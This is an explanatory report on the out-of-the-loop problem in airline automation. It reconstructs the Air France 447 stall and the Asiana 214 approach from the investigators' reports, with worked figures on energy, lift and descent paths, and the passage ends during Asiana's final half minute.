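# Air France 447 and Asiana 214 as failures to take over from automation

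## How airline pilots supervise automation, and what "out of the loop" means

Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009 and Asiana Airlines flight 214 in 2013, each after a control task had passed from automation to the pilots. Writers on aviation safety cite both as cases of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people supervising automation become less able to notice trouble and take manual control.

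On 1 June 2009 Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost its autopilot in cruise over the Atlantic, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea a little over four minutes later, and all 228 people aboard died, according to the Aviation Safety Network's accident database.

On 6 July 2013, Asiana 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of its 291 passengers died. The system that sets engine thrust had stopped holding the plane's speed. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that none of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change.

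### The division of work in the cockpit

Three systems share the routine flying of a modern airliner. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a chosen flight path. The autothrottle (autothrust, on an Airbus) sets engine thrust, usually to hold a chosen speed. The flight director only shows the pilot which way to steer to follow the computed path, using two bars on the main display, one for pitch and one for roll. When the bars form a centred cross, the aircraft is on that path, so a pilot can switch off the autopilot and still follow the path by hand.

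Each system works in a mode, a setting that determines its goal and how it reaches it. The pilot presses a button to choose the mode and dials in a target, such as an altitude of 3,000 feet. A strip at the top of the main display, the mode annunciator, shows the active modes as short codes. Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active and what the system will do next in it. This takes some effort because the modes depend on each other. An aircraft can hold its speed by changing thrust or by raising and lowering its nose. If the autopilot is using the nose to hold a fixed path, the autothrottle has to control the speed. In some climb and descent modes, the autopilot instead pitches the nose to hold the speed while the thrust stays more or less fixed. Some modes also change automatically, for instance when the aircraft reaches the selected altitude.

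Two pilots supervise the automation. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks the flight path and handles other tasks such as the radio and the checklists. A captain can take either role. With the autopilot on, the pilot flying mostly sets targets, and then both pilots watch the automation.

The "loop" in "out of the loop" is a control loop, a repeated cycle of measuring something, comparing it with what it should be, and correcting it. *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA paper (Wiener and Curry, 1980), described flying as a set of nested control loops. The innermost loops, such as damping small side-to-side swings, run too fast for a human, so a machine always handles them. Either a pilot or the autopilot can handle the next level, moment-to-moment steering. Navigation lies outside that, followed by occasional decisions such as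 diverting to another airport. A crew in cruise is therefore in some loops and out of others. For example, the pilots may be busy discussing how to get around a thunderstorm while the autopilot steers.

### Angle of attack and stall

A wing's lift is ½ρV²S·C, where ρ is air density, V the speed, S the wing area and C a lift coefficient. The coefficient depends mainly on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In level flight lift has to equal weight, so an aircraft that slows down must fly at a larger angle of attack. If it loses 10% of its speed, its lift coefficient must rise by about 23% to keep it level.

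Raising the angle of attack increases the lift coefficient only up to a certain angle. Beyond that, the coefficient falls and the wing loses lift, which is called a stall. To recover, pilots must lower the angle of attack, which in practice means pushing the nose down and losing some height. Angle of attack is easy to confuse with pitch, the angle between the nose and the horizon. An aircraft that is dropping steeply with its nose somewhat above the horizon meets the air from far below, so its angle of attack is very large. The A330's displays did not show angle of attack directly, so its pilots had to infer it from other information.

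Aircraft have a smaller margin before a stall at high altitude. The air is thin, and the aircraft cannot simply fly faster to compensate because it has a maximum Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The wing therefore needs a higher lift coefficient, while the angle at which it stalls gets smaller as the Mach number rises. For an A330 cruising at Mach 0.8, the gap between the normal angle of attack and the one that triggers the stall warning is about 1.5 degrees, or some 40 knots of airspeed. A pilot who pulls the nose up at that height can trigger the warning very quickly.

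### A stabilised approach

Most airliners descend to the runway on a 3-degree path, losing about 320 feet per nautical mile. The right approach speed for Asiana 214 was 137 knots, or roughly 2.3 nautical miles a minute, so staying on that path meant descending a little over 700 feet a minute. On a visual approach, the pilots judge the path by looking out at the runway, with help from a row of four lights beside it. Two white and two red lights mean the aircraft is on the path, and more reds mean it is too low.

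Airlines set a height by which a landing approach must be stable, and at Asiana it was 500 feet above the airport. By then the 777 had to be on the correct descent path, at its target speed, with its engines above idle, and descending at about 700 feet a minute, which would bring it to the ground in about 43 seconds. If any of these conditions was not met, the crew had to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away.

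The rule about thrust exists because a jet with its wheels and flaps out needs some power to hold its speed on a 3-degree slope. If the engines are at idle, the aircraft is either slowing down or descending too steeply, and idling engines take several seconds to reach full power. Speed and path can both look fine for a moment before becoming badly wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation called the indications crews usually use to judge an approach "deceptive" in the case of Asiana 214.

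### The out-of-the-loop problem

A pilot who steers by hand learns about the aircraft in the process. When the autopilot steers, the same information is still on the displays, but the pilot has to look for it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a 2017 review by Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, reports that people out of the loop may be slow to detect an automation failure, decide whether to step in, or find the right action, and that sometimes they never manage it. Researchers usually break this problem down into weaker vigilance, poorer awareness of what the system is doing, and loss of practised skill.

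Vigilance suffers partly because people get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch for them. People also come to trust equipment that nearly always works, and so look at it less. The literature calls this complacency, which is a little unfair given how rare failures can be. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. A pilot who flies 20,000 hours in a career would need, on average, 500 careers to see one such failure. They also cite a study of incident reports to NASA, which found a probable vigilance failure in 77% of the cases where the researchers suspected over-reliance on automation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who suspects over-reliance is already more likely to suspect inattention.

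Gouraud and colleagues adopt a definition of awareness with three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot might see that the speed is dropping, understand that the autothrottle will not correct it, and foresee that in half a minute the aircraft will be too slow to climb away. Each level depends on the one before. A pilot who is paying full attention can still fail at the second level by misunderstanding how the system works.

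A pilot's skill includes handling the aircraft and working out what is wrong with it. This skill fades over months and years, whereas vigilance can lapse during a single flight.

It is still unclear how far these components can be told apart in a real person. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, track eye movements to try to separate a decline in alertness from a withdrawal of effort, and they write that the problem remains difficult to characterise, quantify and predict despite decades of research. A flight recorder does not measure whether a pilot was out of the loop, so accident investigators have to infer it from what the crew did and said. A bad takeover alone does not prove it, because a pilot who never learned a manoeuvre would also botch it after an hour of flying by hand.

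### Where the idea came from

By 1980 cheap microprocessors had made it possible to automate much of what pilots did, and Wiener and Curry asked whether this was wise. They credited the automatic ground proximity warning with a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft flown into terrain. But they doubted that automation could eliminate human error, and suspected that cockpits might already be more automated than was best. Designers were turning the pilot into a monitor and standby controller, they wrote, and nobody knew how well people did that job. They asked whether someone who only watches detects failures better or worse than someone who is controlling, whether there is a "warmup" delay when a passive monitor has to take control, and how fast manual skills fade. Airline training staff had reported that skills did fade, but Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had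 named lost flying proficiency as a factor.

Three years later Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, turned these worries into an argument in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants but includes some examples from the flight deck. She begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and gets little support for doing them. Broadly, the operator must monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can.

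Taking over from automation requires more manual skill than usual, because something is probably wrong with the process if the operator has to step in. But manual skill gets worse without use, especially fine timing and the sense of how big a correction to make, so a once experienced operator may be inexperienced after years of watching. Such an operator overcorrects, has to wait to see what each action did, and then can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from the last correction.

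Taking over also requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge of how the process behaves develops through use and is hard to recall if rarely used. Knowledge of the current state takes time to build up. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act immediately after a long period of watching has very little information to act on. Operators can sometimes avoid this problem by shutting a plant down, but Bainbridge gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a system that can't be shut down.

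Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote "Ironies of Automation", thought monitoring an automated system was close to impossible for a person. Vigilance research had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. And if the designer installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen.

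Automation takes away the easy parts of the work, which were also practice for the hard parts. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

This argument is a prediction rather than a measured result, and a cockpit differs from a control room. Pilots hand-fly take-offs and most landings, and they train regularly in simulators. The argument therefore applies most strongly to tasks they almost never do by hand, which probably include flying at cruising altitude. Bainbridge also cited contrary evidence, including a study in which pilots reported planning more during emergencies when the autopilot was flying.

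### Announced and unnoticed takeovers

In this report, a takeover occurs when a control task passes from automation to a person, whether or not the person knows it. In an announced takeover, the pilot notices a signal and knows the task is now theirs, and the danger lies in what they do next. In an unnoticed takeover, nobody is doing the task, because the automation has stopped doing it and the pilot thinks it hasn't.

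Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but warned that they can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until they no longer can. Wiener and Curry had already complained that autopilots tended to fail "gracefully", disconnecting so gently that the crew might not notice. After one such disconnection, a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic lost 30,000 feet before its crew recovered. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a landing gear light that would not come on, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and flew into the ground. An altitude alert had sounded loudly enough for the cockpit voice recorder to pick it up, so an alert does not ensure that a crew knows it has to take over.

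The emergency on Air France 447 began when the autopilot disconnected, which sets off a loud alarm on the A330. The pilot flying took over and immediately said that he had the controls.

On Asiana 214, the pilot flying switched off the autopilot himself, so he knew that he had to control the flight path. He then pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), he misunderstood how the two systems worked together and turned off automatic speed control without meaning to.

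## Air France 447: from autopilot disconnection to impact

In early May 2011, 23 months after the crash, search teams recovered Air France 447's two flight recorders from the Atlantic floor. The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French air accident investigation body, uses their data to reconstruct the flight almost second by second. All times here are in UTC.

### The captain goes to rest

The flight left Rio de Janeiro at 22:29 on 31 May with a captain and two co-pilots, so that each could take a rest. The captain was 58 and had 10,988 flying hours, 1,747 of them on the aircraft type. The co-pilot who later took the captain's seat was 37 and had 6,547 hours. He had more experience than the captain with both the aircraft and the region, with 4,479 hours on the type and 39 trips to South America against the captain's 16. The other co-pilot, in the right-hand seat, was the pilot flying.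 He was 32 and had 2,936 hours, 807 of them on the type, and had made five trips to South America.

Long-haul pilots log many hours but few landings. In the previous six months, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours and 16 landings, and the other co-pilot 204 hours and 9 landings. They would have spent almost all the rest of that time in cruise with the autopilot on.

The route crossed the intertropical convergence zone, a belt of storms near the equator, where a cluster of thunderclouds some 400 km across lay over the planned path. From about 01:35 the pilot flying repeatedly raised the idea of climbing above the cloud. The air was about 11°C warmer than standard, which limited how high the aircraft could go. The recommended maximum was only a few hundred feet above the next normal cruising level, 37,000 feet, and Air France crews liked to keep a margin. The pilot flying considered asking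 for 36,000 feet, a non-standard level. BEA thought his insistence showed some anxiety. The captain preferred to wait and see how the turbulence developed, and never gave him a clear answer.

The captain had some grounds for this, since the turbulence stayed light and he seems to have read the radar picture as normal for the area. But several crews flying through the region that night made detours, some of them large.

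Shortly before 02:00 the captain woke the second co-pilot. He stayed while the pilot flying briefed his colleague on the turbulence, the temperature and the radio. He left the cockpit at 02:01:58, having implicitly made the less experienced co-pilot his deputy but given no instructions for the crossing. The BEA estimated that waiting until the crossing was over would have delayed his rest by about 15 minutes, though most of the airline's captains rested at the same point in the flight.

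The pilot flying warned the cabin crew at 02:06 to expect more turbulence. Two minutes later the pilot monitoring, who had turned up the sensitivity of his weather radar, suggested going left, and they changed course by 12 degrees. They also decided to slow from Mach 0.82 to Mach 0.80. At 02:10:00 the autothrust began slowing the aircraft by reducing N1 (the engine fan speed, which is the usual measure of thrust on this aircraft) from 100% to 84%. The aircraft therefore had less thrust than it needed for level flight when the autopilot disconnected five seconds later.

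### The first 46 seconds

At about 02:10:04 the measured airspeeds began to disagree, and at 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. A sideways gust rolled the aircraft 8 degrees to the right within two seconds, before either pilot had touched a sidestick. The pilot flying took over and moved his stick left, against the roll, and back, which raises the nose. At times during the next eleven seconds he had it three-quarters of the way back to the stop.

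The pilot flying had a reason to correct the roll, although his corrections were so large that they kept the wings rocking. Nothing in the aircraft's behavior gave him a similar reason to pull up. When the BEA simulated the flight without any input from him, the aircraft rolled gradually while its pitch and altitude changed little. The investigators attributed the violence of the first pull partly to startle, but found it harder to explain why he kept pulling.

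The flight controls had meanwhile changed from normal law, in which computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to alternate law, which lacks that protection. The autothrust disconnected about three seconds after the autopilot and left the engines at roughly 84%. The stall warning sounded briefly at 02:10:10 and again at 02:10:13. At 02:10:16, eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot monitoring said "we've lost the speeds", and then called out the change of control law. He had more or less identified the fault, but neither pilot called for the corresponding procedure.

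By then the nose was close to 11 degrees above the horizon. *FDR Chronology*, an appendix to the final report that lists the recorded flight data, shows the aircraft climbing at 5,200 feet a minute by 02:10:18 and at a maximum of 6,900 at 02:10:26. The engines could not have sustained anywhere near this rate. The aircraft was already close to its recommended maximum altitude, which is set so that an A330 can still climb at 300 feet a minute as it reaches it.

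The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and told the pilot flying several times to go down. From 02:10:27 the pilot flying pushed the stick forward, at first about halfway, and the climb slowed. BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), an earlier summary, reports that the rate of climb fell from 7,000 feet a minute to 700. By 02:10:49 the wings were level and the nose had come down to about 6 degrees. The aircraft was at 37,500 feet, 2,500 feet above its cruising altitude, and still rising slowly.

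The pilot flying had only reduced the climb, but the aircraft needed to descend and regain speed. The pilot monitoring went back to looking for the fault, probably because he thought the flight path was now under control. At 02:10:47 the pilot flying pulled the thrust levers back, and N1 dropped to 85% again. Three seconds later the pilot monitoring started calling the captain.

### When the speed displays were wrong

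The cockpit has three airspeed readings, one on each pilot's main display and one on a standby instrument. The BEA determined how long each reading was wrong after the autopilot disconnected.

| Display | Wrong from about | Correct again at about | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (pilot monitoring) | 02:10:08 | 02:10:36 | 29 seconds |
| Standby instrument | 02:10:13 | 02:11:07 | 54 seconds |
| Right (pilot flying) | 02:10:07 at the latest | 02:11:07 | at most 61 seconds |

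The flight data recorder did not store the speed shown on the right-hand display, so the investigators had to infer it from other data, including the memory of two onboard computers. Between 02:10:39 and 02:10:46, the pilot monitoring switched the pilot flying's display to the third measuring system, apparently to give him a good speed. That system used the same probe as the standby instrument, and the probe was still blocked. The right-hand probe had cleared by 02:10:46 at the latest, so the switch kept a wrong speed on the pilot flying's display for about 20 seconds longer than necessary.

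When the left-hand airspeed display recovered, it read 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before the climb. The pilot monitoring had a correct reading for 15 seconds before the long stall warning began. From 02:11:07 all three displays agreed, at about 185 knots, and they stayed roughly correct for another half minute while the pilot flying kept pulling back. The readings failed again later, during the stall. Missing airspeed can help explain how the crew got into trouble, but at least one pilot had a correct reading for much of the decisive minute.

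### What the climb cost in speed

An airspeed indicator works from air pressure and reads low in thin air. At 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 in a standard atmosphere, an A330's display shows 272 knots when its true airspeed is 461 knots, or 237 metres per second. The air was warmer than standard that night, which slightly raises the true speed at a given Mach number, so 240 m/s is a reasonable starting figure.

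If thrust exactly equals drag, the aircraft neither gains nor loses energy overall, and it pays for any height with speed. For each kilogram of aircraft,

½v₁² + gh₁ = ½v₂² + gh₂

where v is speed, h is height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The speed after a climb of Δh is then

v₂ = √(v₁² − 2gΔh)

A climb of 3,000 feet is 914 metres, so

v₂ = √(240² − 2 × 9.81 × 914) = √(57,600 − 17,930) ≈ 199 m/s

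The 3,000-foot climb reduced the aircraft's true airspeed by about 41 m/s (80 knots), or a sixth. The crew could have regained most of that speed by putting the nose down and descending 3,000 feet.

The actual loss of speed was greater, at about 60 m/s. Near the top of the climb the displays showed about 184 knots, which at that height is roughly Mach 0.6, or 180 m/s.

Part of the reason is that thrust was less than drag at the start. BEA calculated that level flight needed an N1 of about 95%, and the engines were at 84%. The pilot flying released the locked thrust at 02:10:23, and the engines took another 12 seconds to reach about 104%. He had also pulled hard enough to load the wings with up to 1.6 times the aircraft's weight, and the extra lift increased drag.

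Most of the extra speed loss seems to have come later. At 02:10:49 the aircraft was flying at Mach 0.68, or about 206 m/s. The 2,500 feet it had climbed by then would alone have slowed it to between 207 and 212 m/s, depending on its exact starting speed, so the climb accounts for most of the loss up to that point. Over the next 20 seconds it gained only another 400 feet, which should have slowed it by about 6 m/s, but it lost roughly 26 m/s. During those seconds the angle of attack was rising past the stall warning threshold, and the resulting drag was more than the engines could overcome even at full power.

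The loss of speed left the wing with too little lift in reserve. At the top of the climb, level flight would have required about twice the lift coefficient used in cruise. The BEA found that the aircraft had by then risen above its lift ceiling, the greatest height at which the wing can support it at a given Mach number.

### The stall

The stall warning came on again at 02:10:51, at an angle of attack of 6 degrees, and this time sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying set maximum thrust and pulled the stick back, up to two-thirds of the way to the stop, and within six seconds the angle had passed 10 degrees. About two seconds after the warning started, the aircraft began to vibrate, probably from buffet, the shaking caused by disturbed airflow over the wing. Airbus later ran test flights in similar conditions, and its pilots judged the buffet at about 10 degrees strong enough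 to deter anyone from increasing the angle further. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning or the shaking.

The aircraft reached its highest point, 37,924 feet, at 02:11:10 and began to fall. The pilot flying mostly kept pulling back on the stick. On an A330, the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, adjusts automatically so that the pilot doesn't have to hold the stick in one place. Over about a minute it moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, and it stayed there until the end of the flight. By 02:11:35 the angle of attack was about 30 degrees and the aircraft was descending at 6,800 feet a minute. The pilot flying said he had no control of the aircraft at all. The pilot monitoring took over, but the pilot flying took control back almost at once.

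The captain returned to the cockpit at about 02:11:42, a little over a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was near 35,000 feet, close to its altitude when he left, but it was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. Within a few seconds the stall warning stopped, because the aircraft's computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. The captain had not seen the climb, his colleagues told him only that they had lost control and tried everything, and he did not identify the stall either.

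At 02:11:47 the pilot flying reduced the engines to idle, and a little later he extended the airbrakes for three seconds. Both actions fit a belief that the aircraft was going too fast. By 02:11:58 it was descending at 15,300 feet a minute. He pushed the stick forward several times, once to the stop for two seconds, and the nose went down, but he never held the stick forward for long. At 02:13:32 he announced that they were about to reach 10,000 feet. Both co-pilots then moved their sticks at the same time. The one in the left seat pushed forward continuously for 15 seconds, and for part of that time the other pulled fully back.

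For the rest of the flight, every valid angle-of-attack reading was at least 35 degrees. The ground proximity warning sounded from 02:14:17, and the recording ended at 02:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. At that point, the nose was 16 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft was moving over the sea at 107 knots and descending at 10,912 feet a minute (108 knots).

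### When recovery was still possible

Until the long stall warning began, recovery would have been fairly easy. The loss of reliable airspeed was clearly survivable. BEA examined thirteen other cases in which it had happened to A330s or A340s in cruise. None of the aircraft left its normal flight envelope, and apart from a few deliberate descents they stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, even though there was no sign that any crew had followed the official procedure.

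Recovery was still possible just after 02:10:51. The investigators wrote that nine seconds into the warning, only pushing the nose down and descending could have brought the aircraft back within its limits. They thought the pilot flying's continued nose-up and neutral inputs after that made recovery uncertain and perhaps impossible.

The investigators were less consistent about whether the crew could still have regained control when the captain returned. In one passage they wrote that it was "doubtless already too late", but in another they wrote that at roughly 02:12, as the aircraft passed 31,500 feet, an extremely determined crew with a good understanding of the situation might perhaps have managed it. Their simulation could not settle the question. It stopped at 02:10:54 because the mathematical model of the aircraft was valid only for conditions that test pilots had flown.

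Some of the public discussion was about whether the aircraft was in a "deep stall", a condition known mainly from jets with the horizontal stabiliser on top of the fin. The turbulent wake of the stalled wing can envelop the stabiliser, and the pilot may then be unable to push the nose down. The Flying magazine article *Air France 447* concluded that the aircraft was "deeply stalled, but it was not in a deep stall".

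The flight data show that the controls still worked at around 20,000 feet. Between 02:12:33 and 02:12:42, after a short push on the stick, the nose went from about 5 degrees above the horizon to 2 degrees below it. The angle of attack fell from about 43 degrees to 39, and the displayed airspeed briefly recovered to 153 knots. A crew that kept pushing might have ended the stall, but the stabiliser was set almost fully nose-up and would have worked against them, and nobody has shown how much height the recovery would have taken.

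## Asiana 214: the approach to San Francisco

Asiana 214 got into trouble in clear daylight with working airspeed displays. Half an hour before the landing, the wind was 6 knots, visibility was at least 10 miles and there were a few clouds at 1,600 feet, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*. The aircraft began to drift too high about 14 nautical miles from the runway, about four and a half minutes before impact. Most of the figures below come from the NTSB's accident report, which the aviation writer James Albright quotes at length in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*. Times are local.

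### The crew and the missing glideslope

An instrument landing system guides aircraft to a runway with two radio beams. The localizer shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centreline, and the glideslope shows whether it is above or below the 3-degree path. At San Francisco that day the localizer worked but the glideslope was out of service, which the crew knew well before the descent. The pilot flying planned to follow the localizer and manage the descent himself by choosing descent rates for the autopilot.

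Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Opens Asiana Crash Hearing* (2014) reports that NTSB staff concluded the outage should not have resulted in a crash. This seems right. The crew had the runway in sight from about 17 miles away and could also check their path against the four lights beside it. The navigation display also had a computed indication of the vertical path. According to Rosenkrans's *Lasting Impact* (2015), NTSB investigator Roger Cox pointed out that the crew could even have had the autopilot follow it. But the outage did remove an aid that the pilot flying had used on every earlier approach in his 777 line training.

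The pilot flying Asiana 214 was 45 and had 9,684 flying hours, more than three times as many as his counterpart on Air France 447. He had been a captain on the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that he had only 33.5 hours on the 777, over eight flights. He was partway through the stage of training in which a pilot new to an aircraft type flies passengers under an instructor, for which Korean rules required 20 flights and 60 hours. Outside the simulator, he had never flown a visual approach in a 777 without a glideslope, and he told investigators that the prospect had stressed him. Of the three instructors who had flown with him before, one rated him above average, another remembered nothing special, and the third thought he was badly prepared and counselled him at length.

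The instructor, in the right-hand seat, was both in command of the flight and the pilot monitoring. He was 49 and had 12,307 flight hours, 3,208 of them on the 777. He had qualified as an instructor on 12 June, less than four weeks earlier, and this was his first passenger flight in that role.

A relief first officer sat behind them as an observer, while a relief captain stayed in the cabin. The observer had been on seven trips through San Francisco as a 777 first officer but had not landed there on any of them. At 11:12 the instructor asked him to monitor well and tell them immediately if anything looked strange, according to the cockpit voice transcript in Gregor's (2013) *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation*.

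### Where the aircraft should have been

The height of a 3-degree path is the distance to the runway multiplied by the tangent of 3 degrees, which is 0.0524. A nautical mile is 6,076 feet, so five miles out the height is

5 × 6,076 × 0.0524 ≈ 1,592 feet

The NTSB used 1,650 feet above sea level for the same point. Most of the difference arises because the path normally crosses the near end of the runway at about 50 feet, so that the wheels touch down further along. The airport is also 13 feet above sea level.

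The path drops about 318 feet per mile, so at the target speed of 137 knots, or 2.28 miles a minute, an aircraft needs to descend at

2.28 × 318 ≈ 730 feet a minute

At 174 knots, the speed of Asiana 214 five miles out, it would need about 920 feet a minute.

The table compares the aircraft's height with the height of the path, taken as 60 feet plus 318 feet per mile. The NTSB's distances are rounded, so the differences could be wrong by a few tens of feet.

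| Distance to runway (nautical miles) | Aircraft's height (feet) | Height of 3-degree path (feet) | Difference (feet) | Speed (knots) | Descent rate (feet a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.1 | 4,800 | 4,540 | 260 high | 215 | 900 |
| 9.5 | 3,900 | 3,080 | 820 high | 185 | 1,000 |
| 6.3 | 2,600 | 2,060 | 540 high | 178 | 1,500 |
| 5.0 | 2,085 | 1,650 | 435 high | 174 | 1,000 |
| 2.9 | 1,300 | 980 | 320 high | 165 | 1,000 |
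| 1.3 | 500 | 470 | 30 high | 137 | 1,200 |
| 1.0 | 331 | 380 | 50 low | 130 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 219 | 280 | 60 low | 122 | 900 |
| 0.35 | 39 | 170 | 130 low | 103 | 700 |

### How the aircraft got too high

At 11:23:17, when the aircraft was 14.1 miles out and only slightly high, the approach controller told the crew to slow to 180 knots and hold that speed until five miles from the airport. The autopilot was in a mode that controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, so when the pilot flying selected a lower speed, the autopilot raised the nose and the descent rate fell from about 900 feet a minute to 300.

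At 11:23:57 he changed to a mode that holds a chosen descent rate, and soon settled on 1,000 feet a minute. This was too slow to stop the aircraft drifting further above the path. A displayed airspeed of 188 knots at 4,000 feet corresponds to a true airspeed of about 200 knots, and at that speed a 3-degree path requires a descent of roughly 1,060 feet a minute.

At 11:24:53, as the landing gear went down 8.5 miles from the runway, the instructor said in Korean that they seemed a little high. The pilot flying asked whether he meant too high, then said he would descend more and selected a descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute. The NTSB estimated that the aircraft was about 900 feet above the path, although the altitudes and distance in its report imply something closer to 700. The steeper descent was bringing the aircraft closer to the path, but about half a minute later the pilot flying went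 back to 1,000 feet a minute while still more than 500 feet too high. A common rule of thumb allows 300 feet of height per mile, or about 1,900 feet at 6.3 miles, where the aircraft was at 2,600 feet.

More drag would have let the crew descend steeply without speeding up. The pilot flying could have extended the flaps earlier or used the speedbrakes, which are panels that rise from the wings. Rosenkrans reports that, according to NTSB investigator William Bramble, the next flap setting, flaps 20, was available 11 or more miles out. The pilot flying called for it about 4.5 miles out.

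So at the five-mile point the aircraft was both high and fast. The energy equation used for Air France 447's climb gives a rough estimate of the excess energy. Slowing from 174 to 137 knots releases as much energy as descending about 510 feet. An aircraft on the correct path at 174 knots would also have to lose that much, but Asiana 214 was 435 feet too high as well, so it had nearly twice as much to lose.

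Test pilots from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, tried the rest of the approach in a simulator. Starting at 2,085 feet and Asiana 214's speed, they could not stabilise the approach by 500 feet without exceeding the airline's maximum descent rates. Starting at 1,650 feet and the same speed, they did so consistently. A crew that stayed on the path could therefore have managed the controller's speed instruction. The approach was also, by this result, already in serious difficulty about half a minute before the autothrottle became involved, although the crew could still have gone around safely.

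### A climb command, then idle thrust

At 11:25:43, about 5.5 miles out, the pilot flying mentioned the missed-approach altitude of 3,000 feet, which the aircraft would climb to in a go-around. Setting it in the altitude selector was normal preparation, but from then on the selected altitude was above the aircraft.

At 11:26:12 he called for flaps 30, the landing setting. The aircraft was doing 174 knots and the limit for that setting was 170, so the instructor had to wait. While he waited, at 11:26:25.7, the autopilot changed to flight level change mode, which takes the aircraft up or down to the selected altitude. The pilot flying later said he had considered pressing the button to descend faster but could not remember whether he had. The NTSB concluded that he had pressed it. According to Bramble, the pilot had apparently forgotten selecting 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier.

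The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation started a climb. The nose began to rise and the thrust levers moved forward. About three seconds later, 3.5 miles from the runway, the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot. He pulled the thrust levers back, and they reached idle at 11:26:33. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, and he did not realise that it had stopped controlling speed.

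He then pushed the nose down. At 11:26:38 he selected the final target speed, 137 knots, while the aircraft was still flying at 165. For the next half minute he needed to slow down and descend, so idle thrust was suitable, but it would become a problem once the aircraft reached its target speed.

The instructor said "it's high" at 11:26:44, and the descent rate rose to 1,500 feet a minute and later to 1,800, more than twice what the path required. At 1,000 feet the aircraft was still 243 feet too high. Asiana's limit below that height was 1,000 feet a minute, and the observer began calling out "sink rate, sir". Lacagnina credits him with three such calls, but the transcript has two from him and a third, less clear one from an unidentified speaker. The descent did become less steep, although the observer told investigators that the pilots were slow to respond.

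During these calls the instructor radioed the tower a second time, because the controller had not immediately answered the first transmission. The controller cleared the aircraft to land at 11:27:07, when it was between 600 and 700 feet up.

### At 500 feet

Asiana 214 descended through 500 feet at 11:27:14.8, 1.3 miles from the runway and about 80 seconds after the five-mile point. It met three of the airline's criteria for a stabilised approach. Its speed was 137 knots, its flaps and landing gear were set for landing, and the lights showed three white and one red, which meant it was close enough to the correct path.

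The aircraft failed the criteria for descent rate and thrust. It was sinking at 1,200 feet a minute, about 65% faster than the path required and above the limit of 1,000. Its engines were idling at a fan speed of 24% N1, while a steady approach needed about 56%. Either failure required the crew to go around.

The aircraft was on the correct path and at the correct speed only briefly. At 137 knots, a descent rate of 1,200 feet a minute gives a path of about 5 degrees, so the aircraft was crossing the 3-degree path and would soon be below it. It had also lost 14 knots in the previous 20 seconds, and nothing was set up to stop it from losing more.

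An electronic voice announced "five hundred". The pilot flying asked for the landing checklist, and the instructor declared it complete about a second later. At 11:27:19.8, at roughly 400 feet, the lights changed to two white and two red, and the instructor said they were on the glide path. They were, but the aircraft was still descending at 1,100 feet a minute and its speed had dropped to 134 knots.

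The NTSB thought the pilots either missed the two deviations or considered them minor and easy to fix. Continuing the approach broke Asiana's rules but was ordinary behaviour for airline pilots. The NTSB's report cites industry figures that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to landing.

### The last half minute

About four seconds after the instructor's call, the aircraft was below the path. The pilot flying raised the nose, at first from 2 degrees to 4, which slowed the descent but, with the engines at idle, also reduced the aircraft's airspeed. From 11:27:23, it fell from 132 knots to a minimum of 103 in less than 24 seconds.

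The pilot flying later said that he had seen three red path lights and thought that a fourth would mean failing his training flight. He also said that a bright light had briefly blinded him, and that he then looked down at his instruments and saw that the speed was low. The instructor saw no such light. Both pilots recalled three red path lights at 500 feet, but based on the recorded flight path, only one would have been red.

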